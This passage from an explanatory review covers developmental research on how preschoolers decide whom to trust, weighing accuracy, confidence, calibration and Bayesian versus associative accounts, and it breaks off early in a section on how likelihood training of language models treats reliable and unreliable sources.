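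Accuracy can also matter more to preschoolers than accent. In an experiment by Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013), 72 four-year-olds heard one speaker with a native accent and one with a foreign accent. They believed whichever speaker had been more accurate, whether the accuracy rates were 100% and 0% or 75% and 25%. This differs from the result with 14-month-olds, who copied a man less after hearing him speak Russian, but those infants had no evidence of how well he could light lamps.

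Past accuracy may not outweigh an informant's looks. *Selective Trust in Preschoolers*, a review of 45 studies published between 2008 and 2018, describes an experiment by Igor Bascandziev and Harris with 132 children aged four and five. The children preferred the more attractive of two informants even when she had made more mistakes, which the researchers had not predicted. In another study it describes, children favoured an informant of their own sex only when both informants had been equally accurate.

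Children also use agreement between speakers. Gillis lists not being a dissenter among the qualities that make preschoolers prefer a speaker. In a 2009 study, Corriveau, Maria Fusaro and Harris showed 3- and 4-year-olds several people pointing to the object they thought an unfamiliar name referred to. All but one pointed to the same object, and the children sided with the majority. When only the dissenter and one member of the majority remained, the children still preferred the member of the majority.

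Following a majority makes sense if people form their opinions separately. Suppose each of three people is right 80% of the time. Two choose one object, the third chooses another, and one of the two objects must be correct. The chance that the pair is right and the dissenter wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, while the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The majority is therefore right 80% of the time. But if the second person had copied the first, there would be only one independent opinion on each side, and the odds would be even. A child who follows a majority without considering whether its members copied each other is using a rule that works only when people decide independently.

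In 2023, Anna-Elisabeth Baumann and colleagues tested a nonhuman informant by pairing a robot that named familiar objects correctly with a person who named them wrongly. The 5-year-olds preferred to learn new names from the robot, while the 3-year-olds showed no clear preference. The design was the same as Jaswal and Neely's comparison of a reliable child with an unreliable adult, and the older children again put accuracy first. The study didn't test how children would treat a machine whose errors are rare or hard to spot.

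### What the studies show together

*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combines 88 experiments from 51 studies of children aged three to six. It includes separate analyses of informants' knowledge, their social traits, and cases where the two conflicted.

| What differed between the informants | Result |
|---|---|
| Knowledge or accuracy | Medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable informant, stronger at four than at three |
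| Social traits | Medium-to-large preference for the informant with positive traits |
| The more knowledgeable informant had worse social traits | No reliable preference for her at three, but a consistent one from four to six |

When one woman in Pasquini and colleagues' study gave four correct names and the other gave none, 3-year-olds believed the accurate woman about 0.6 standard deviations more than chance would predict, and 4-year-olds about 2.0 more. By a common convention, an effect of about 0.5 is medium and one of about 0.8 is large. Pairing an informant who is always right with one who is always wrong produces a larger effect than children would show when choosing between two ordinary adults.

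The result for conflicting cues fits the experiments with familiar teachers, where accuracy began to affect children's choices at age four. The 3-year-olds in the conflicting-cue experiments had no reliable preference for the knowledgeable informant, but they may not have preferred the other one either, so the result doesn't show that they prefer nice people to knowledgeable ones. The average result for children aged four and over doesn't hold in every case, as the experiment on attractiveness shows. Most of this research also comes from the United States (27 of the 45 studies in the review), and most samples with reported backgrounds were white and middle class.

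### When there is only one informant

A child choosing between two informants' names for an object must reject one of them, even if she would have believed either informant alone. A strong preference for the accurate informant is therefore not evidence that the child is sceptical of the other one. Experiments with a single informant test scepticism more directly, and 11 of the 45 studies in the review used only this design.

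Young children can be very trusting in these experiments. In 2010, Vikram Jaswal and colleagues had an adult tell 3-year-olds that a sticker was in one place when it was in another. The children looked where she said and found nothing, but went on believing her in later rounds. Other 3-year-olds saw her silently mark the wrong place with an arrow, and they soon learned to look in the other place. Both groups had the same evidence that she was misleading them, so these children seem to have had particular trouble doubting what someone told them. Kimberly Vanderbilt, Gail Heyman and David Liu reported in 2014 that preschoolers also trusted a previously inaccurate informant if nobody contradicted her.

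In a later study by Vanderbilt's group, which the review describes, 3- and 4-year-olds placed less trust in people who showed that they didn't know the answer than in people who clearly meant to deceive. The 4-year-olds were more distrustful than the 3-year-olds. Children may therefore find it easier to recognise that someone doesn't know the answer than that someone who does know is lying. That would fit Koenig and Harris's finding that 3-year-olds avoided an ignorant speaker but not an inaccurate one.

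Children are much less gullible about things they already know. All 61 children in Corriveau and Harris's experiments gave the right name for every familiar object, even when their own teacher had just given a wrong one, though hearing the right name from the other teacher may have helped. One condition in Pasquini and colleagues' study is a better test. One woman named three objects correctly and the other named none correctly, but both were wrong about one of the objects, so the children heard no correct name for it. Of the 92 children whose data were kept, 81 rejected both names and gave the correct one themselves. The other 11 accepted a wrong name, usually from the woman who had been right about the other objects, apparently because of her record.

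Children's own observations also limit their trust in an informant. In Clément, Koenig and Harris's *The ontogenesis of trust* (2004), most 4-year-olds expected an accurate informant to remain accurate and believed her over an inaccurate one, but they ignored her when she contradicted something they had seen. The 3-year-olds were less selective about which informant they trusted.

Children in the sticker experiment also had first-hand evidence against the adult, but it came from earlier rounds. They had to infer from several empty hiding places that the next claim would be false too, whereas children in Clément and colleagues' study could compare the informant's claim with what they had just seen. This difference may explain why children can reject a false statement about something in front of them and still believe the same person about something hidden.

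## How children weigh confidence against accuracy

The 3-year-olds in Koenig and Harris's experiments avoided an informant who said she didn't know what things were called. People usually give subtler signs of doubt, such as saying "I guess", shrugging or letting their voice rise as in a question. A child can use these signs to decide whom to believe, but some people sound sure regardless of how much they know.

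### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Confidence is how sure a speaker sounds, and accuracy is how often she is right. Calibration is how closely her confidence matches her accuracy. A well-calibrated speaker sounds sure when she is right and unsure when she is wrong.

Suppose Dana and Ruth each name 20 objects:

| Speaker | Right when she sounded sure | Right when she sounded unsure | Right overall |
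|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 12 of 20 | Never sounded unsure | 12 of 20 |
| Ruth | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 12 of 20 |

Dana and Ruth are equally accurate overall, but Dana is more confident and Ruth is better calibrated. When they sound sure, Ruth is right 90% of the time and Dana 60%. If they give different names for a new object, both sounding sure, and one of them is right, the probability that it is Ruth is (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 86%. If Ruth had sounded unsure, that probability would be about 22%.

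A child who counted correct answers would have no preference in either case, and a child who favoured confident people might choose Dana both times. Only a child who had noticed when each woman was right would trust Ruth when she sounded sure and Dana when Ruth didn't.

### Believing whoever sounds sure

Children respond to other people's confidence from an early age. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue to their credibility* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) describes a 2010 experiment by Birch and two other colleagues in which 2-year-olds preferred to copy people whose faces and gestures looked confident. *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2001 study by Sabbagh and Baldwin in which 3- and 4-year-olds took account of whether a speaker claimed to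 know which toy a new word referred to. In 2007, Jaswal and Malone found that 3-year-olds relied more on a confident speaker than a hesitant one when the claim was unexpected.

Older preschoolers still show only a moderate preference for confident speakers. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014), 48 four- and five-year-olds watched two women give different facts about unfamiliar animals. One said "Oh, I know!" and raised a finger, while the other said "I guess" and shrugged. Children believed the confident woman 59% of the time (p = 0.03). In one of Gelpí and colleagues' experiments, about 72% of 36 four-year-olds followed a speaker who was sure over one who said she was guessing.

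### When the confident speaker has been wrong

Brosseau-Liard and colleagues showed another 48 children the same two women, but first had the women talk about four familiar animals. The confident woman was wrong every time, claiming for example that whales live in the ground, while the hesitant woman was always right. Each woman kept her manner when they went on to the unfamiliar animals.

The children now believed the confident woman 41% of the time, slightly less than chance (p = 0.048). Most of the change came from the older half of the group, aged about five years and two months or more, who believed her 32% of the time, compared with 49% for the younger half.

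Forgetting doesn't explain the younger children's indifference. Afterwards, 35 of the 48 could say which woman had been right about the familiar animals, and the trend with age remained when the researchers left out the children who couldn't. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues suggest that younger children may not know that a person's record is a better guide than her manner. Or they may know this but find it hard to ignore a confident manner when it is in front of them and the mistakes are in the past.

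A confident manner seems to have made up for much of the trust a speaker lost by being wrong. When Pasquini and colleagues had 4-year-olds choose between two equally confident women, one always right and the other always wrong, the children believed the accurate one 88% of the time. The older children in the animal study believed the accurate but hesitant woman 68% of the time. The comparison is loose, because one study used names for objects and the other used facts about animals. Children in the animal study also found one set of answers more believable regardless of who gave it, and this affected their choices at least as much as the women's record did.

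### Confident and wrong, or unsure and wrong

In the animal study, one woman was sure and wrong, and the other was unsure and right. Both were badly calibrated, so the study couldn't test whether children care about calibration. Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* by comparing 5- and 6-year-olds with adults.

In an experiment described by Birch and colleagues, adults and children heard two witnesses disagree about who had hit a ball through a window. Both witnesses confidently named a culprit and were sure that the day had been sunny. One was also sure that the ball was red, while the other thought that "maybe" it was blue. At first, both adults and children tended to believe the witness who was sure of everything. They then learned that the day had been sunny and the ball was white. Each witness had been right once and wrong once, but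 only one had been sure of her mistake. Adults switched to the witness who had expressed doubt, while children continued to believe the one who had been sure of everything.

The children were ignoring fairly weak evidence. Suppose we credit each witness with nine right answers and one wrong one, as in the earlier calculation, and then add only the statements she made with confidence. The first witness's record is then 10 right out of 12, and the second's is 10 out of 11. If only one of them is right about the culprit, the odds favour the second by just two to one. Adults also stopped using calibration when they had to do another task at the same time, so children may fail to use it because keeping track of both confidence and accuracy is demanding.

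Birch and colleagues concluded that children understand calibration earlier, from about age four or five. In their first experiment, 502 children aged 3 to 12 watched a confident woman and a hesitant woman say what was in some boxes. Either both women had looked inside or neither had. About 72% of children judged the confident woman to be smarter when both had looked, compared with about 54% when neither had. This difference appeared at around age five. When neither woman had looked, older children were more likely than younger ones to call the hesitant woman smarter.

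However, the researchers told children that both women were wrong only in the condition where neither had looked. When both had looked, children could assume the confident woman was right. A child who cared only about accuracy would favour her in that condition and have no preference in the other, which is close to the overall result. Children's choices of whose names for new animals to accept or ask for also changed much less between conditions than their judgements of who was smarter. The 5- and 6-year-olds chose the confident woman 57% of the time when both had looked and 48% when neither had.

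In a second experiment, both women were confident but only one had looked in the boxes. Children aged four to eight preferred to learn new names from her 58% of the time. Birch and colleagues take this as evidence that even 4-year-olds value justified confidence, but a child who ignored confidence would also prefer the woman who knew what was in the boxes.

The third experiment separates the two explanations better because both women were hesitant. A child who tracks calibration should prefer the woman who hadn't looked, since she had good reason to be unsure, while a child who tracks knowledge should prefer the woman who had looked. Even 7- and 8-year-olds did not take into account whether the women's hesitancy was justified.

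Children can also fail to see when certainty is impossible. In a 2016 study by Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil, one person gave an exact number for the leaves on all the trees in the world, and another said that nobody could know. Only children older than nine chose the second person as the better expert, although even the youngest understood that some facts are harder to find out than others.

### Modelling what a speaker knows about herself

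Gelpí and colleagues model calibration as a hidden property of the speaker, which they call self-knowledge. A speaker with self-knowledge says she is sure when she knows and that she is guessing when she doesn't, apart from occasional slips. A speaker without it says either at random. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer both whether the speaker has self-knowledge and whether she is generally knowledgeable.

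A simplified version of the model shows why a confident mistake should reduce trust in a person's later confidence. Suppose that 80% of people have self-knowledge, the value that best fitted adults in one experiment, and that people who know the answer always give it correctly. Anyone who gives a wrong answer must then have been ignorant. A person with self-knowledge would always admit this, while a person without it would do so half the time. If someone says she is guessing and is wrong, the probability that she has self-knowledge therefore rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 89%. If she says she is sure and is wrong, she can't have self-knowledge, so listeners should ignore her confidence next time.

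The researchers tested this with a machine that played music when someone put the right block on it. Two informants recommended the same block, one saying she was sure and the other saying she was guessing. That block failed all six times, and the other block worked every time. The informants then recommended different blocks from a new pair, and both said they were sure. Adults tended to follow the informant who had earlier said she was guessing. The 49 four-year-olds split close to evenly between the two informants.

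Four-year-olds may still be able to use calibration. The 95% interval for their choices runs from 41% to 68%, which is wide enough to include a modest preference. In an earlier experiment with one informant, a model that used accuracy but not self-knowledge fitted 4-year-olds' data better than the full model by a factor of only about three. In the new experiment, a model that used neither fitted best, although Gelpí and colleagues note that the models made similar predictions.

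The 3-year-olds forgave mistakes even more readily. Before seeing the machine work, 85% chose the block that a single informant had recommended. After that block had performed worse than the other, only 19% did. But when the same informant recommended a block from a new pair, about 80% followed her advice. Whether she had been sure or guessing the first time made no clear difference.

### Do children think confident people know more?

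A child can believe a confident speaker without thinking the speaker is knowledgeable, for example because the speaker seems dominant. In a University of Ottawa thesis, *An Investigation of the Epistemic and Social Credibility Cues Guiding Children's Selective Social Learning*, Fobert (2024) tested what children expect of a confident person when she is no longer speaking.

In the first study, 84 children aged three to eight watched two women name pictures that the children couldn't see. One woman sounded sure and the other hesitant, but the children couldn't tell who was right. The experimenter then read aloud names written on cards, and the children guessed which woman had written each one. The second study used the same procedure with 87 other children, who could see the pictures. The confident woman was wrong about four out of five, and the hesitant woman was right about all of them.

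The table shows how often children thought the confident woman had written a card.

| Name on the card | Age | Accuracy unknown | Confident woman mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 to 5 | 58% | 44% |
| Correct | 6 to 8 | 66% | 23% |
| Incorrect | 3 to 5 | 52% | 61% |
| Incorrect | 6 to 8 | 40% | 86% |

The school-aged children expected the confident woman to be right and the hesitant one to be wrong, but reversed this once they had seen who was accurate. Confidence alone led them to think the confident woman would know more words, but not that she would know more facts, be nicer or have more skills. After seeing the hesitant woman give correct names, they thought she knew more words and facts and was kinder.

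The younger group did not reliably use confidence to form expectations, though the result for correct names narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). In the second study, they reliably linked incorrect names to the woman who had been wrong, but they did not reliably link correct names to either woman. Fobert concludes that accuracy outweighs confidence from age three to eight, but the younger group's averages combine very different results. The 5-year-olds attributed 83% of incorrect names to the inaccurate woman, much like the older children, while the 3- and 4-year-olds were close to 50%. There were only 13 five-year-olds, so the exact age of the change is uncertain.

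In the third study, 111 children aged five to eight saw one informant openly disagree with another, either politely or rudely. They judged the informant who disagreed to be more confident and less kind, but they didn't use the disagreement to decide whom to believe. The two impressions may have cancelled each other out.

### Why a toddler can follow confidence and a preschooler can seem to ignore it

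The first Ottawa study seems to contradict the evidence that 2-year-olds prefer confident people, possibly because it asked a different question. The earlier experiments mostly asked children to respond to what someone was doing or saying confidently at the time, while Fobert asked whether children expected a confident person to know more afterwards. A child could follow someone who looks sure about a toy without concluding that the person knows more about other things.

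*You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* fits this explanation too, because the women's manner stayed the same throughout. The results of Juteau, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?*, also fit. One informant started out confident and became hesitant, while the other did the reverse. A child who sees confidence as a lasting trait should be influenced by how each informant began, while a child who thinks it depends on the situation should follow whoever sounds sure now. Fobert and Gelpí and colleagues both report that 4- and 5-year-olds treated confidence as situational.

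Children sometimes set aside a person's past accuracy, which is often sensible because people may know one thing and not another. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 5-year-olds had to find out what was in a box. The children chose someone who had looked inside over someone who hadn't, even when the person who had looked had been wrong before and the other had been right.

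The younger children in the Ottawa studies had probably noticed the women's confidence. Fobert reports that 26 four- and five-year-olds who watched the same videos, six of them from her first study, sided with the confident woman on 73% of trials when she later named new objects. But the card task may have been too hard for some of the younger children. The 3- and 4-year-olds did no better than chance even in the second study, where they had seen who was right. Pasquini and colleagues found that children of these ages can use a clear difference in accuracy. Their performance in the first study is therefore weak evidence that they don't connect confidence with knowledge. A simpler test would let them choose which woman to ask about a new object before either had said anything about it.

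## Is selective trust an inference about knowledge or a simpler process?

Preschoolers who prefer an accurate informant may have concluded that she knows more words. Or they may just like her better, or have stopped listening to the inaccurate one. The standard two-informant task can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have had to change it.

### A model of knowledge and intent

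Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, describe a child who infers whether an informant knows the right name and whether the informant means to help. In their model, an informant who knows the name always believes the right one, and an informant who doesn't know it believes one at random. A helpful informant tends to say what she believes, and an unhelpful one tends to say something else. The child hears only the name and has to infer the informant's knowledge and intent from it.

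A simplified example shows what a child can learn from one mistake by an adult. Suppose there are four possible names for an object, helpful informants always say what they believe, and unhelpful ones never do. The child initially thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the adult knows the name and a 0.6 probability that the adult is helpful, the values that best fitted 4-year-olds. The adult then misnames a spoon.

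| The adult | Starting probability | Chance of a wrong name | Probability after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows and is helpful | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows and is unhelpful | 0.24 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Doesn't know and is helpful | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Doesn't know and is unhelpful | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

After the adult makes a mistake, the probability that she is ignorant rises from 40% to 56%, and the probability that she is unhelpful rises from 40% to 67%. If the child had started 90% sure that adults are helpful, the same mistake would have raised the probability of ignorance to 83% and the probability of unhelpfulness to only 25%. A trusting child should therefore blame mistakes mostly on ignorance.

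The model includes intent because of an experiment by Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber. A puppet looked under two cups and pointed to the one that supposedly hid a sweet. Four-year-olds followed the puppet every time, but after an adult warned them that it was a "big liar", they chose the other cup about 77% of the time. The puppet had looked, so a child who considered only its knowledge would have kept following it.

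Three-year-olds followed the puppet even after the warning. Shafto and colleagues attribute this to a stronger expectation that people are helpful, because the best-fitting value of that expectation for 3-year-olds was 0.9. But they kept the expectation about knowledge at 0.6 for both ages, so they could not tell whether changing it would have explained the difference as well. They also acknowledge that 3-year-olds may not know what "liar" means. Eaves and Shafto (2017) later modelled a much wider range of ages and again found that reasoning about intent changed while reasoning about knowledge hardly did.

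The model's predictions for 4-year-olds correlated with their behaviour at 0.82. When the researchers fitted the model to only one of the two experiments, the overall correlation fell to 0.72 or 0.63, depending on which one. They also set the effect of the warning by hand, lowering the puppet's helpfulness to 0.1. The model therefore describes what a child should do once she believes the puppet is a liar, but doesn't explain how she comes to believe it.

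### Why don't children trust the accurate informant more?

Suppose a child has no idea how accurate adults are, so that every rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. After an informant has given r correct names out of n, the informant's expected accuracy is (r + 1) / (n + 2). This is 5/6 for an informant who has been right four times out of four, and 1/6 for one who has been wrong all four times.

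If they then give different names to a new object, the odds in favour of the first name are

(5/6 × 5/6) / (1/6 × 1/6) = 25

If one of the two must be right, there is a 96% probability that it is the first. A child who always picked the likelier name would choose the first every time. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiment, 4-year-olds believed the accurate woman 88% of the time and 3-year-olds 67%.

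Part of the gap may come from how children turn beliefs into choices. In Shafto and colleagues' model, the child chooses between informants in proportion to the chance that each will give the right name. If those chances are 5/6 and 1/6, she would choose the accurate informant 83% of the time. Children may also suspect that both informants are wrong. If there are many possible wrong names, the probability is 81% that the accurate informant is right, 3% that the other is and 16% that neither is. A child who guessed in the last case would choose the accurate informant about 89% of the time overall.

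The prediction also depends on children's starting beliefs about new adults. The earlier calculation, which gave every new adult credit for nine correct names and one wrong one, predicted 88%. Confusion between the women could also lower the prediction. Children would have to lose track and guess on about 18% of trials to bring it from 96% down to 88%. They would have to guess on about 63% to bring it down to 67%, which seems a lot even for 3-year-olds.

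Children's preferences are weaker than an inference model predicts, but this doesn't count against inference because the difference can be explained in so many ways. For the same reason, a model gains little support from matching their preferences.

### Simpler explanations

A child could also arrive at these preferences by association. Suppose she starts out expecting that what a woman says will match what the child sees 50% of the time. Each time the woman names something, this expectation moves a quarter of the way towards 100% if the name matches, or towards 0% if it doesn't. Four matches would raise it to 84%, and four mismatches would lower it to 16%. The child reaches these values, which are close to 5/6 and 1/6, without thinking about what anyone knows.

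Cecilia Heyes, who explained infants' selective copying in a similar way, suggests that such an expectation could affect word learning through attention. The child expects a speaker's words to fit what she is looking at, and an inaccurate speaker keeps violating that expectation. The child therefore starts paying more attention to the accurate speaker and learns more of the new names that speaker uses.

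Heyes places this within a broader theory that distinguishes behaving according to a rule from knowing the rule. In *Blackboxing* (2016), she points out that biologists describe animals as following rules such as "copy when uncertain", usually without asking what happens in the animals' minds. In *Who Knows?* (2016), she compares most of these animals to planets, which move in ellipses without knowing any rule. A cook who waits for the oil to smoke, by contrast, knows the rule and can state it.

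One of Heyes's examples is a study of frog-eating bats that had learned to find food at a loudspeaker playing one sound, A. Some of the bats then found food there on only half their visits, while a companion fed at a loudspeaker playing another sound, B. These bats came to prefer B, but bats that always found food at A still preferred A, even with a companion feeding at B. The bats seemed to follow the rule "copy when dissatisfied". Heyes argues instead that the missing food had made A less attractive, and the two groups approached B equally often when it was tested alone. The companion did matter, because bats without one stayed with A, but it may only have led the others to food they then found for themselves.

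According to Heyes, only humans also follow rules about whom to copy, as cooks follow recipes. These rules concern who knows what, and people can state them and learn them from others. In one experiment, adults relied more on an adviser who had an incentive to help them than on one who had an incentive to mislead them. This difference disappeared when the adults were told that neither adviser knew which option they were recommending. The adults therefore considered both knowledge and intent, as in Shafto and colleagues' model. Heyes thinks that, at least when copying what people do, children younger than four or five are more like planets, which move in regular patterns without using rules.

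A child might also form a general impression of an informant as good or bad, like the school-aged children in Fobert's study who thought the accurate woman was also kinder. Such a child would prefer the names the accurate woman uses, but should also prefer her in matters unrelated to words.

### Learning the word before learning about the speaker

*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* (Schütte, Mani and Behne, 2020) tested the attentional explanation in a preregistered experiment with 42 five-year-olds, who heard a new word before they knew which speaker was accurate. The experimenter said she was building a toy and needed a part called a "Mido". Two women on a screen each pointed to a different object and said it was the Mido. The children then saw one woman name four familiar objects correctly and the other name them all wrongly. The experimenter had left the room, so the children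 couldn't ask her for help.

When she came back and asked which object was the Mido, 29 of the 42 children (69%) chose the one the accurate woman had named. 31 (74%) did so when the objects were rearranged on paper and the women were gone. Children had spent about 28 seconds watching each woman name the familiar objects, and those who looked longer at the accurate woman were no more likely to choose her object.

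Of the 42 children, 17 said they had chosen an object because of how well the women named things, and 16 of those 17 had picked the accurate woman's object. Only 13 of the other 25 had. The group's preference therefore came almost entirely from children who could give the reason for it. They gave their reasons after choosing, though, so some may have made them up to justify the choice. Noticing which woman was accurate wasn't enough to make children choose her object, since all but two of the 42 could say who was better at naming things.

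The experiment rules out an attentional explanation but not every associative one. If an animal has encountered a light together with a tone, and the light later comes to signal a shock, the animal may also start to fear the tone. A child who remembers which woman named which object could likewise become uneasy about an object once the woman who named it starts making mistakes. Schütte and colleagues replayed the naming for children who didn't remember it and excluded those who still couldn't, so all the remaining children had this memory.

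A task in Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024), *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, helps with this problem. Two women again gave the same name, "toma", to different objects, this time after one had been accurate and the other inaccurate. Of 36 five-year-olds, 26 chose the accurate woman's object when asked for the toma. When asked for the "blicket", a word neither woman had used, 25 chose the inaccurate woman's object. A child who merely liked the accurate woman's object, or felt uneasy about the other one, should have chosen the same object both times. These children seem to have decided that the accurate woman's object was the toma, so the other must be the blicket.

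Children can also remember a name without accepting it. In a 2009 study by Mark Sabbagh and Dana Shafman, 4- and 5-year-olds could recall which object an ignorant speaker had named, but they didn't use her word when the experimenter asked for the object's name. They had evidently paid enough attention to learn what she said.

### Toddlers who trust both speakers

Schmid and colleagues also gave the toma task to 2-year-olds, who showed no preference. In the first study, 12 chose the accurate woman's object, 17 chose the other and three chose both or neither. The researchers then doubled the number of times each woman said the word, to make it easier to learn. This time, 20 of 35 chose the accurate woman's object and 14 chose the other. Eye-tracking might have picked up a preference that the toddlers couldn't yet act on, but it showed none in either study.

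In a third study, each woman taught a different word for a different object, so the children didn't have to choose between them. Two-year-olds now looked towards the right object when they heard either word. They could therefore learn words in this setting, even from the woman who had been inaccurate.

The studies could still have missed a small preference. Of the 63 toddlers in the first two studies who chose one object, 32 chose the accurate woman's (51%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 63%). When the toddlers in the third study had to pick out objects by hand, 23 of 35 were correct for the accurate woman's word and 16 of 35 for the other's (p = 0.10). The studies were not preregistered, and toddlers often learn less from a screen than from a person in the room.

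The result seems to conflict with studies in which 18-month-olds learned fewer words from an adult who had misnamed familiar objects. But each infant in those studies met only one adult, so an inaccurate adult may have made the whole situation confusing. In some of this research, infants with an inaccurate adult were also worse at finding a ball when asked for one. Distrust of the adult's new words doesn't explain this, because the infants already knew the word "ball".

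The 5-year-olds trusted selectively and could also judge the speakers explicitly. When asked which woman was good at naming things, 32 of 35 chose the accurate one. The researchers suggest that preschoolers rely on such judgements, while toddlers trust everyone by default. Default trust would be reasonable for a toddler, since most people who talk to her are helpful and know more words than she does. But the experimenter didn't ask the 2-year-olds to judge the women, because pilot testing had shown that the question was too hard for them. The studies therefore don't establish whether the toddlers failed to judge the women or judged them but didn't use the judgement.

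### Knowing what someone is good at

If children infer what a person knows, their trust should depend on the subject. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy tested this in 2015 by introducing preschoolers to one person who was good at naming things and another who was strong. Children chose the first for tasks that required knowledge and the second for tasks that required strength. Both people had a good quality, so the children couldn't have used a general good impression to decide whom to choose. Only children who could correctly describe the two people were selective in this way.

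In other tasks, children generalise further. Koenig and Harris found that preschoolers also used an informant's accuracy with names to decide whether to believe her about what new objects were for. This could be a sensible inference, because someone who knows the names of household objects probably knows their uses too. Concluding that she is kind is harder to justify, unless the child thinks a less accurate speaker was wrong on purpose.

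Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, propose that children make all three judgements using one causal understanding of how knowledge affects action. Including the decision about who to inform is useful because someone's ignorance is a reason to inform them but also a reason not to trust them. A child who merely disliked people who make mistakes would have no particular reason to inform them.

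### Mistakes with an excuse

A mistake is weak evidence about someone's vocabulary if she couldn't see the object. In 2009, Erika Nurmsoo and Elizabeth Robinson showed children a speaker who misnamed familiar objects while blindfolded, then named new ones with the blindfold off. Children aged three to five still preferred the names given by a speaker who had been accurate.

That preference is reasonable even for a child who excuses the mistakes. If the child ignores them completely, the blindfolded speaker's expected accuracy is still 1/2 and the accurate speaker's is 5/6, which favours the accurate speaker by five to one. The better test pairs the blindfolded speaker with someone who made similar mistakes while able to see. A child who excuses the blindfolded speaker's mistakes should favour that speaker by five to one, since the other speaker's expected accuracy is 1/6. But children as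 old as seven showed no preference.

The same researchers got a different result when children worked with a puppet to identify a hidden toy. Children aged three to five were more willing to believe a puppet that was now well informed if its earlier mistakes had come from a lack of information than if it had made them while fully informed. This game centred on who had which information, whereas children in the other task had to remember the blindfold and work out why it mattered. They may also have had good reason to distrust the blindfolded speaker, because naming objects she couldn't see showed that she was willing to speak without knowing.

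In *Children's Selective Learning from Others*, Nurmsoo, Robinson and Butterfill (2010) conclude from a broader review that children treat informants with reasonable scepticism. The blindfold experiments suggest that this scepticism can be crude, with children holding mistakes against a speaker regardless of the cause.

### When children can check for themselves

Children often have their own evidence as well as someone's word. An ideal learner would combine the two by multiplying the odds. Suppose one of two blocks makes a machine work three times in four, and the other only once in four. An informant with an expected accuracy of 5/6 recommends block A, so the odds are five to one in favour of A being the better block. The child then sees A work once in three tries and B work twice. These results favour B by nine to one. The combined odds are nine to five in favour of B, which is a probability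 of 64%. If the informant had only been guessing, the probability would have been 90%.

The same observations should lower the child's estimate of the informant's accuracy from 83% to about 77%, because the informant has probably just been wrong. The drop is small because the child can't be certain which block is better.

Preschoolers tend to believe what they have seen over what an informant told them. It is less clear whether they then trust that informant less, because most 3-year-olds in the music-machine experiment trusted the same informant again after seeing the block she recommended do worse.

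A child who keeps trusting an adult after one mistake may still be reasoning well. If the child starts by treating the adult as someone who has made nine correct claims and one wrong one, a single clear mistake lowers the adult's expected accuracy only from 90% to 82%. This reasoning is harder to apply to the 3-year-olds in Jaswal's sticker experiment, who kept believing an adult who had repeatedly misled them. Jaswal and colleagues have linked this kind of trust to weakness in inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. On that view, a child may have good evidence that an adult is misleading her and still struggle not to act on what the adult says.

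### What each account must concede

Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn From Others*, favour the view that simple associations and reasoning about knowledge both contribute to selective trust. They analysed 63 papers on selective word learning, covering 6,525 participants. Children's tendency to accept the names given by the accurate informant was not reliably related to age, but their tendency to ask her for a name increased with age. Accepting a name could rely on an early associative process, while asking for one may require a child to think about who knows the answer.

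It is hard to infer children's mental processes from their age. Researchers may give older children harder tasks, which would hide an improvement, and the meta-analysis by Tong and colleagues gave small and large samples equal weight. It did find that children's acceptance of an informant's names increased with age when the informants differed only in knowledge or accuracy. If an early associative process were enough for the toma task, Schmid and colleagues' 2-year-olds should have shown some preference.

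Supporters of the compromise also have to specify when each process operates, because two processes can explain almost any result after the fact. Researchers could test the compromise by giving 5-year-olds a second task to do while they choose between informants. If association is automatic and reasoning takes effort, distracted children should still prefer an accurate informant to an inaccurate one, but they should no longer pick the strong person for tasks that need strength and the knowledgeable person for names.

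Reduced attention can't explain why 5-year-olds reconsider a word they have already learned, or why they apply an unfamiliar word to the inaccurate speaker's object. Those who favour association can add links between speakers, objects and words, but their account is then no longer obviously simpler than one in which the child thinks a speaker is bad at naming things. A general impression of people as good or bad explains too little on its own, because preschoolers can choose between two people with different strengths.

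Most of the basic accuracy results would look the same whether or not children were inferring what each informant knows. The clearest evidence for inference comes from children aged about four and over, and even at five, many children prefer neither informant's claim or can't explain their choice. Judging that someone is bad at naming things also takes much less reasoning than working out what she could see, what she believes and whether she means to help. The liar experiment suggests that 4-year-olds can take account of a person's intentions when an adult describes them, but the blindfold experiments suggest that much older children don't always work out for themselves why someone was wrong.

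## What likelihood training does with reliable and unreliable sources

A large language model learns from far more people than any child does, and many of them are wrong. During pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a corpus of text, and plain likelihood training gives every token equal weight. Even so, the model may end up trusting an encyclopedia and an anonymous forum to different degrees.

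### What the loss rewards

The loss is the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −(1/N) × sum of log p(token given the tokens before it), over all N tokens

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is low when those probabilities are high. Every token has the same weight, 1/N.

Suppose one passage occurs many times in the corpus, and token x comes next in a share q(x) of those cases. If the model gives x the probability p(x), its average loss on these tokens is

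−sum of q(x) × log p(x) = −sum of q(x) × log q(x) + sum of q(x) × log(q(x) / p(x))

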